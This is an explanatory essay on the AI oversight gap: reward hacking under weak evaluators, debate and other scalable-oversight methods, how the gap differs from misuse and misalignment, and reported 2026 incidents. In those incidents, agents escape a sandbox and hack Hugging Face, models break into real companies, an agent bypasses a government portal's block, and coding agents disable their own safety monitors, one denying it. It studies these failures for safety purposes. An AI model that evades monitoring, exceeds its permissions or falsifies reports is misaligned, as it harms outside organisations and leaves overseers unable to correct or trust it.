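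The judges had only three to ten minutes for each output, so they may have lacked time more than ability, and the experiment doesn't isolate complexity. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found a more serious problem in the code, which they described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). In the question task, the software cut the passages so short during training that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage at all. Training a model this way can teach it to sound right but is unlikely to make it more accurate.

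Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the question task with full passages and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model as well as on the shortened passages. They did not repeat the part with human judges. Wen's team replied that they had limited the reward model's information by design, because real evaluators also lack information.

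The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training makes models misleading, but they do show what can happen when the evaluator assigning rewards cannot tell correct work from incorrect work.

More recent evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which an AI model judged the work of a much more capable one during training on competition-style mathematics. The judge saw each problem and solution in full, but not the correct answer. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the judge's scores kept going up, a pattern researchers call reward hacking. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions included text made to look like commentary from the judge or another participant. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

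A human examiner would probably notice if a solution included a claim that it had already passed, so this trick may not work on people. But training still moved the model towards persuasion once that earned more reward, even though the model could solve many of these problems.

### Using AI to check AI

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided, usually by using other AI systems. In an early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people consult an unreliable chatbot on difficult questions (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). People using the chatbot did better than either they or the chatbot had done alone.

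People can often confirm a flaw once they know where it is, and AI-assisted critique makes use of this. For example, one model writes a program, and a second model checks it and reports that it crashes if a customer's name contains an apostrophe. The supervisor can test that claim by entering such a name, without understanding the whole program. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which such critiques helped people catch flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also reported flaws that did not exist.

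Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, responding to each other over several rounds. A judge who could not have answered the question alone picks a winner, and in training the winner gets the reward. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that honest argument becomes the best way to win.

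Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 human judges, using questions about ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 58%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The best result, 65%, came from combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to the confident ones.

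Debate made people more accurate, but they were still wrong in 42 cases out of 100, compared with 50 for guessing. A supervisor with that error rate is not much of a safeguard. Debate did not reliably improve the accuracy of AI judges. It helped one leading model, made no clear difference to several others, and cut a small model's accuracy from 72% to 48%.

Elasky and colleagues offer a possible reason for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on code and logic puzzles, and a critic helped the weaker judge in three. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less when it had a critic, which resembles automation bias in people. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A single critique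 also helped nearly as much as a longer exchange, and would take less computation.

Debate looks more useful as a way of training models. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong, accuracy peaked at about 75%, against 73% without the critic and 77% for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. On questions with no known answers, developers could not see when accuracy had begun to fall, so they could not simply stop training in time. But the critic learned tricks too, and in early trials it won almost every exchange by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words.

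Researchers are also trying to reduce the influence of persuasion. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. This method beat debate by about 6% with the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate with stronger ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) goes further by letting a user accept an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance were one in two and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass ten of them about one time in a thousand. However, finding ten such checks is easy for a calculation and much harder for a pension reform.

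### When the supervised system pulls ahead

All these methods use a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system, and the gap between the two may grow. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of a wider gap by having AI models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and an overseer tries to prevent it. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

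Engels and colleagues used the results to project how often oversight would succeed if the supervised system were 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program on purpose | 10.0% |
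| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the most successful, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens. The exact figures mean little today because they are projected from trends in simple games between older models that the researchers had told to misbehave. In every game except the backdoor one, the overseer gained more from extra ability than its opponent did.

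Kenton and colleagues have since seen something similar in actual training. When they weakened the judge by cutting most of the reasoning it was allowed to do, reward hacking started sooner. Adding another round of debate brought accuracy nearly back to the level the normal judge had reached with a shorter debate. Oversight could therefore still help when the capability gap was wider, but more of it was needed.

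An obvious objection to using one AI system to supervise another is that the supervising system also needs supervision. A third system could supervise it, but that system would need a fourth, and so on. If people could judge whether the supervising system was doing its job well, they might not have needed it.

One reply is that the chain can start with a system simple enough for people to check themselves. That system helps them check a slightly stronger one, which then helps with the next. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2018 proposal of this kind, recursive reward modelling, in which each generation of models helps provide the feedback that trains its successor. Engels and colleagues call the general approach nested scalable oversight. Every step must work, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

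Their formula shows when adding intermediate systems helps. Suppose overseeing is the easier job, so that an overseer beats an equally capable system 99 times in 100, and that skill on both sides rises at the same rate as general ability. Suppose also that the system to be supervised is 800 points stronger than the trusted overseer, which is just enough to cancel that advantage. Supervising it directly would work half the time. With one intermediate system, each of the two steps succeeds 91% of the time, and both succeed 83% of the time. Using five steps raises the overall success rate to about 88%, but using twenty lowers it to 78% because the small chances of failure add up. If overseeing is the harder job between equally capable systems, extra steps do not help.

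So the regress need not be fatal, but this reply assumes that overseeing is easier than evading oversight and that the steps fail independently. Later systems may have learned to miss the same faults as the first, and two debaters might cooperate to fool the judge instead of exposing each other. Even without these problems, an 88% chance of success would be alarmingly low for anything people cannot undo, though acceptable for work they can redo.

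## How this risk differs from misuse

Many people treat weak human oversight as a separate problem from misuse. They claim that misuse requires a person who intends harm, while an oversight gap can lead to harm that nobody intends. Their view draws on cases such as Knight Capital's $460 million loss and the sale of metal cubes below cost at Anthropic, which nobody at either company wanted.

The claim is only that if the danger of either intended or unintended harm vanished, the other would remain. It does not imply that unintended harm is more likely or worse than intended harm. Two thought experiments can test the claim.

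### Each risk without the other

Misuse requires someone with bad intentions, but AI can also cause harm when every developer and user means well. Suppose a hospital's AI agent books follow-up scans but skips patients who have changed address, because it treats them as having left the area. Staff see a full calendar and thousands of correct appointments. Everyone involved would want to know about the missing ones, but nobody notices until November, when a patient falls ill with a tumour that a scan in March would have shown.

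Suppose instead that the hospital's director can see and understand everything the agent does, and can stop any action before it takes effect. She has no oversight gap. But if she wants to blackmail patients, she can have the agent search their records for embarrassing diagnoses, and her oversight of the agent will make her better at blackmailing them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for future AI agents with general abilities. They think that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but that aligned AGI would also create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger of misuse, although better ones need not. A system that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to someone who wants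 to cause serious harm.

The blackmail example depends on the director herself meaning harm. If she were honest and a clerk tried the same thing, her perfect oversight would let her stop him. Closing an oversight gap therefore also reduces misuse by anyone a well-meaning overseer supervises, while a wide gap makes criminals harder to detect. The two risks can exist separately, but in practice they will often occur together.

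### What stops a criminal may not stop an error

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, sorts risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intentions, because different defences work against different adversaries. The plan for misuse is to keep malicious people away from dangerous capabilities. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, offer its riskiest abilities only to vetted users, and watch for suspicious behaviour. They can also protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can often remove the other safeguards.

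Most of these measures do little when a trusted user's agent goes wrong unseen.

| Safeguard | A fraudster wants an agent to send scam messages | A trusted clerk's agent starts paying the wrong supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | May expose a false name | The clerk passes, because she is who she says she is |
| Refusal of harmful requests | The model may decline | Her request was harmless, so there is nothing to decline |
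| Access for vetted users only | Probably keeps him out | Lets her in |
| Cap on what the agent may send or spend | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Review of the agent's actions | May catch the scam | May catch the error, if the reviewer can recognise it |

Identity checks, refusals and vetting work when something is wrong with the person or the request, but the clerk and her request are both fine. Caps and reviews can help whether or not the person or the request is the problem, because they apply to what the agent does.

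"Limiting access" can therefore mean restricting who may use a model, which Shah and colleagues would do against misuse, or restricting what the model itself can reach, which they would do against misalignment. The second is like a bank restricting an employee who might be stealing from it. A company could control very well who uses its models and still let its AI agents open every file it owns.

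The tests for the two risks also differ. Testers pose as malicious customers to check defences against misuse. For defences against a misaligned model, they prompt or retrain the model to attempt something harmful and see how far it gets. Passing one test is weak evidence that a company would pass the other.

### Wrong goals and plain mistakes

An oversight gap is also different from misalignment. The error would be misalignment if the hospital's agent left out the patients who moved because its training rewarded it for keeping missed appointments low, and people who have just moved miss more of them. It could also be a plain mistake, if the hospital changed how it records addresses without giving the agent the new codes. Either way, the patients go without scans, and the overseer needs a list of people without appointments to notice the error.

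Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by their cause. They count a harmful output as misalignment if it comes from something in the model or its training that the designers would not endorse, even if the model could not state the reason. If a model jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, that is a mistake, because the cause lies outside the model. The distinction helps engineers decide whether to retrain the model or give it better information.

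Misalignment is also harder to catch than a plain mistake, because a misaligned system may learn to hide what it is doing, so any oversight gap is likely to be wider. *Rogue AIs*, a chapter in a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, contrasts AI systems that pursue their own goals with oil spills and nuclear contamination, which are hard to clean up but do not resist the cleanup.

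Researchers disagree about how much harm plain mistakes could do. Shah and colleagues expect such mistakes to be much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, by which they mean significant harm to humanity. Ordinary safety engineering is usually enough to deal with errors when there is no adversary. Shah and colleagues make exceptions for military uses and for AI research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone recognises the danger.

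Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, that even if developers solved alignment, "pure malfunctions" would occasionally occur, and that one of these could trigger a loss of control once AI systems had enough capability, access and permissions.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Shah and colleagues' confidence depends on people continuing to test systems, release them in stages and check their actions automatically. Speed and complexity make these checks harder to do well, so the oversight gap matters for mistakes as well as misalignment.

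### Cases that do not fit neatly

A sales manager tells an agent to win a contract by any means, and the agent breaks into a rival's email to read its bid. If she hoped it would do something like that, this is misuse. More likely she didn't think about it, in which case she was reckless but did not intend the break-in. By Shah and colleagues' definitions, that would probably be misalignment, since the agent could have worked out that its developer would object. Both sorts of safeguard might help, because the model could refuse to break in and a reviewer could block the attempt. Her order was still dangerous. *Rogue AIs* suggests that agents with ambitious goals and little supervision are especially likely to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.

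The distinction is harder to draw when a man directs an agent to copy itself around the world and resist every attempt to shut it down. He is misusing the agent, but if he succeeds, he can't stop it either, even if he changes his mind. In the comments on David Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) ("x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival or future), Rob Bensinger discusses a would-be dictator who fails to align his AI. Bensinger would call the result an accident, because the dictator's goals no longer matter if he cannot achieve them. That makes sense for predicting what happens next, but less so for prevention, since an identity check or a refusal might have stopped the misuse at the start. It seems better to say that misuse led to a loss of control.

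Developers may also neglect a risk they know about. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a person in early 2018 after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the brake to have prevented the crash. The engineers had feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. This was not misuse, because nobody wanted a death, but the engineers had widened the oversight gap by disabling a safeguard.

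The last case involves no obvious wrongdoing. A hospital lets its brain-scan tool put urgent cases first. The tool does well, so a year later the hospital lets it issue "clear" reports without a radiologist. After a few more good years, the hospital stops training people to read scans. Managers approve every step on good evidence, but eventually nobody there can check the tool or do its job. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists this kind of over-trust among the ways to lose control, describing how a system's good record leads the people in charge to stop scrutinising its outputs.

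The patients may be better off throughout, and the tool may never fail badly. The handover is still an almost pure example of an oversight gap, because nobody misused the tool and it need not be misaligned. Apollo Research's summary of its report describes a "state of vulnerability", in which the conditions for a serious loss of control exist but nothing has happened yet. AI systems could create this state by expanding their own access, but so could people who deliberately give capable systems wide permissions in high-stakes settings.

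### Where the classifications disagree

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gathered 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications. It sorted each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. Humans cause 39% of the listed risks and AI systems 41%. The outcome is intentional in 34% and unintentional in 35%. 62% of the risks arise after release and 13% before it. For the remaining risks on each question, the sources were unclear or gave some other answer. These figures count what researchers have written about, so they cannot show which risks are more likely.

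Misuse fits easily into this scheme as a risk that a human causes intentionally. In the hospital example, an AI system would have caused the missing appointments unintentionally. But Slattery and colleagues call an outcome intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, whether a human or an AI system pursues it. A misaligned AI system can therefore cause "intentional" harm that no person wanted.

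They also sort risks by subject, and put "malicious actors and misuse" in a separate domain from "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The oversight gap has no heading of its own, but parts of it appear under overreliance, loss of human agency, lack of transparency and governance failure. This is roughly what one would expect, because the gap lets many different errors grow.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think dividing risks into accidents and misuse puts too much emphasis on the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. On one view of the First World War, for example, Europe's railways helped cause it even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

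Hendrycks and colleagues divide the dangers into malicious actors, competitive pressure, organisational failures that lead to accidents, and rogue AI. Shah and colleagues divide them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and say that these overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights. Shah and colleagues also define misuse more narrowly than usual, counting only harm that goes against the developer's wishes. A company that built an AI system to hurt people would not be misusing it under this definition.

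Almost every scheme classifies the gradual handover of power to AI differently. Shah and colleagues treat gradual loss of control as a structural risk and leave it outside their plan. *Rogue AIs* includes a version in which people slowly hand power to groups of AI systems that start behaving in unintended ways only years later. Slattery and colleagues' list would place the handover under loss of human agency, a part of human-computer interaction. Bengio and colleagues cover part of it under systemic risks.

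Definitions of loss of control vary just as much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as an AI system departing so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. This is close to an oversight gap in which something is already going wrong. But the hospital's tool never leaves its authorised constraints, because managers keep widening them. The definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would fit that case better. It refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025).

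Stix and colleagues found that some definitions of loss of control require that there be no clear way to regain it, while others, including the EU code's, do not. A US Senate bill they quote is much broader and includes any AI system that pursues goals its designers did not intend, which would cover even the coin-collecting agent. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise false alarms over small failures and miss the early signs of large ones.

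They propose three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. The vending-machine agent's losses would belong here.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

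The scale helps distinguish minor failures, such as a bad month at a vending machine, from human extinction, which the Senate bill's wording does not. However, Stix and colleagues leave out gradual human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, so their scale has no clear place for a permanent handover of control to AI that everyone survives.

The Institute for Security and Technology grades the warning signs of loss of control from level 0, where there are none, to level 5, where control mechanisms fail and corrections no longer work. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. When the institute published the scale, it called loss of control hypothetical and thought the evidence for malicious use was much more solid. That was a reason to monitor the two risks differently, but it does not make loss of control a form of misuse.

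### Whether the machine only does what people put in

Arthur Samuel, the checkers programmer, raised a more basic objection in his 1960 reply to Wiener, which Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces in part. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". If so, all harm from a working machine ultimately comes from what some person intended, and there may seem to be no risk separate from misuse.

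But a person can intend a goal without intending everything that follows from it. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory intended to make bottles but also went bankrupt. An overseer may fail to see Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" in time. Wiener had also already rejected the idea that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Samuel's account fits modern AI less well than it fitted the programs of 1960, because developers now choose the training data and rewards, but nobody writes most of the rules the model follows.

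Even if Samuel was right about the machine's will, the oversight gap remains, because a machine could carry out a foolish instruction too fast for anyone to stop it, and that would not be misuse. Wiener wrote in 1952 that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quotes this with some approval, then complains that Wiener later developed an almost paranoid obsession with automation. Samuel thought those later fears had proved largely unjustified and that computers had done people a great deal of good. That was a fair reading of the record in 1981, but it bears on how likely serious harm is, not on whether the harm would be misuse.

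### Whether this is just negligence

Krueger would object from the other direction. He thinks most of the danger lies between "accident", which makes a disaster sound unforeseeable, and "misuse", which makes it sound like the work of a supervillain. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone else in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. Without regulation, he expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, as he would expect with any technology whose harms fall largely on others. On this view, calling the problem an "oversight gap" could easily play down that recklessness.

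Several people who replied to Krueger defended the distinction. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to separate disasters that the people who turned on an AI system wanted from those they did not, because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about villains. He also pointed out that the word "accident" need not excuse anyone, since the commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Bensinger thought that talk of "recklessness" would make engineers examine their own feelings, find nothing reckless there, and stop worrying about the AI.

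Krueger is right that an oversight gap does not make harm blameless. A company that knows its reviewers cannot keep up and then adds another thousand agents has chosen to risk other people's money or safety. But negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and an oversight gap can exist even when people are careful, because nobody is able to catch the problem in time. The engineer who could not judge the 300-page battery plan is an example. To find her employer negligent, a court would have to decide how much oversight was reasonable, which is hard when nobody knows how much would have been enough.

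### Whether disasters have separate causes at all

Safety engineers might reject any attempt to sort disasters by cause. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay based on a 2026 conference talk and named after a book by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, argues that a disaster never has a single root cause, and that even behind a malicious act is a network of people and processes that could have prevented the harm. Barrett and colleagues add that harm can result from the way an organisation's AI systems interact, even when every system works exactly as its developers trained it to.

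A single incident can involve both misuse and poor oversight, so arguing over which one it really was would be a waste of time. A successful scam needs a fraudster, but it may also need a model that complied, a monitor that missed the messages, and a manager who cut the monitoring budget.

Harm from an oversight gap can have different kinds of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. An oversight gap is like the steepness of the slope. A criminal, a wrong goal or a misread address can each trigger harm, and removing the criminal doesn't narrow the gap. Unlike snow, an AI agent can act on the people and institutions that are supposed to control it, a complication that *Engineering a Safer World* also stresses. The agent could, for example, tamper with the logs they rely on. A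 misaligned agent could therefore widen the gap that lets it do harm.

Misuse and an oversight gap are different kinds of problem, because misuse is a way for harm to start and an oversight gap is a failure of the means to stop it. When both contribute to the same disaster, people will reasonably weigh them differently depending on whether they want to punish someone or prevent another disaster.

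## What recorded incidents show about failed supervision

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for a severe loss of control, but warned that good evidence was getting harder to collect. Models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a developer might release a model without knowing what it could do.

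An AI agent that Anthropic was testing had already broken into outside computer systems in January, but nobody at Anthropic found out until August. By then, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into several other organisations. None of this was the severe loss of control that Bengio and colleagues had in mind, since people could still shut the agents down. But there is now a record of how supervision fails when agents act on real systems, which barely existed in February.

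For each incident, it is useful to ask whether anyone intended the harm, whether supervisors could see it, how long it lasted, who noticed it, what stopped it, and what damage followed.

### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into test software from inside a sandbox, a sealed environment that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

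Some of the 898 exercises were probably impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and on 8 July some of them found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the exercises were scored.

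Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, and many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that it went beyond their task. A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. They were trying to get around a check on how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

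OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled later alerts did not understand this was happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in the same hacking exercises. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared.

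The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face machine on 11 July. In under 13 hours they gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI received its decisive alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking its research systems, and connected the two events a day later.

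People had perhaps half a day to prevent the worst of the intrusion, but OpenAI took eight days to notice it. Knight Capital's staff had noticed their problem almost at once but struggled to understand it. OpenAI's staff understood the intrusion fairly quickly once they looked, but the company's monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though a monitor can catch an incident more easily when its makers have already studied it.

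The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets, The Record reported. Its security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but complained that the models' safety filters hindered the work.

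The investigation of the attack was also hard to supervise. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The attacking agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases found were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer and not people, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, and the investigation's scope did not include OpenAI's safeguards.

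### Break-ins that came to light months later

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for similar incidents. It went through 141,006 runs and within a day had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its model Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these cases. The search missed the January case, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

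An outside firm had built all four exercises. Claude was told to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text, and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to step in, whereas speed had been the difficulty at Hugging Face. Nobody was checking the logs closely enough while the tests ran. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything either.

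The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised in its reasoning that the company was real but continued, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company was real, and stopped. However, when Anthropic re-ran that model from earlier points in the same test, it usually kept attacking.

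In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they treated what they found as part of it. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

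Anthropic's first interpretation relied heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and the company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. This is a problem for supervision in general, because a model's written reasoning is one of the main things overseers rely on. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release tests had given it no warning of misalignment this severe, which is close to what Bengio and colleagues had feared.

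In June, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked the agent in the Australian case to research public spending on medicine. A government website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information. The agent got past the block, though nobody had asked it to hack anything, and reached aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

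The delay in reporting the breach alarmed the government more than the damage did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents released in parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. It said it spent the last four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It e-mailed a public mailbox for security tips, where staff found the message about a day and a half later. The government's own systems had also missed the intrusion, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian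 government health portal* (2026).

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October. In both, the agents were doing ordinary engineering work inside the company, and there was no break-in. On 3 October, one agent took an instruction not to post messages as a reason to silence safety alerts. The monitor kept recording, but nobody was warned. In a case dated 6 October, another agent removed a safety monitor from a program it was moving to a new set-up. It denied this when the user asked directly.

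Both agents had considered whether to leave the monitoring alone, then interpreted a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. OpenAI rated neither case at its highest severity level, the only one that alerts its security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically. Neither case seems to have harmed anyone. Still, the overseer lacked signals she needed, as Wiener's patient did, and in these cases the agents she was supposed to control had cut them off.

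OpenAI says it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the agents' behavior. One possibility it raises is "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too intent on finishing the job (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The company is also testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored and look for reasons to justify it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). The false denial is harder to explain as persistence, although a model can also be wrong about what it has done. Two cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

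### What each incident is evidence of

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | Medicare portal | October cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend the harm? | No, though the task was to hack test software | No, though the task was to hack a fictional target | No | No |
| Could supervisors see it? | Staff saw early signs, but monitors of the agents' reasoning were off | Only in logs that nobody checked closely enough | Only in OpenAI's records; Australian systems missed it | One monitor kept recording but alerted nobody; an agent removed the other |
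| How long did it last? | 11 to 13 July at Hugging Face; until at least 19 July inside OpenAI | About 10 to 34 hours per run | Part of one morning | Unclear |
| Who noticed, and when? | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI on 19 July | Anthropic, up to about seven months later | OpenAI, within eight weeks | OpenAI, within 17 days |
| What stopped it? | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI later shut down the tests | One model stopped itself; no supervisor stepped in | No known intervention | Nothing automatic |
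| What was the damage? | Stolen credentials, private code and limited internal data | Stolen credentials and access to real data; malicious software on 15 systems | Access to non-public statistics and file names | Weaker monitoring; no known outside harm |

The evidence is strongest for late detection. In the incidents in the first three columns, the developer learned of the break-in only after it was over, and in two of them only because the developer went back to look. The October cases were discovered sooner, perhaps because they happened inside OpenAI in work that people were using.

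The clearest case of failed containment happened at OpenAI in July, when agents broke out of an environment that engineers had tested and believed secure. The Medicare agent got past the government's barrier. Anthropic's agents already had an open route to the internet, so they did not need to break out, and the October agents had no barrier to cross either.

The evidence of misaligned conduct is fairly strong for the Hugging Face attack, because so many agents recorded that they were exceeding their task and went ahead. It is also strong for Mythos 5, on Anthropic's second reading. For the Medicare agent, the evidence is mainly that it did not accept the website's refusal. A manager's question about health spending would hardly authorise an employee to do the same.

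A capability for large harm is the hardest of these to establish. The agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to parts of a real company's systems, and later to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Someone who wanted to destroy data could probably have done a lot of damage with that access, but the agents were looking for hints about a test. None of them prevented people from shutting them down. On Apollo Research's scale, the Hugging Face attack seems to fall between a deviation and a bounded loss of control. The damage was modest, but OpenAI had to rebuild a cluster, and it was still finding and shutting down versions of the model on 29 July.

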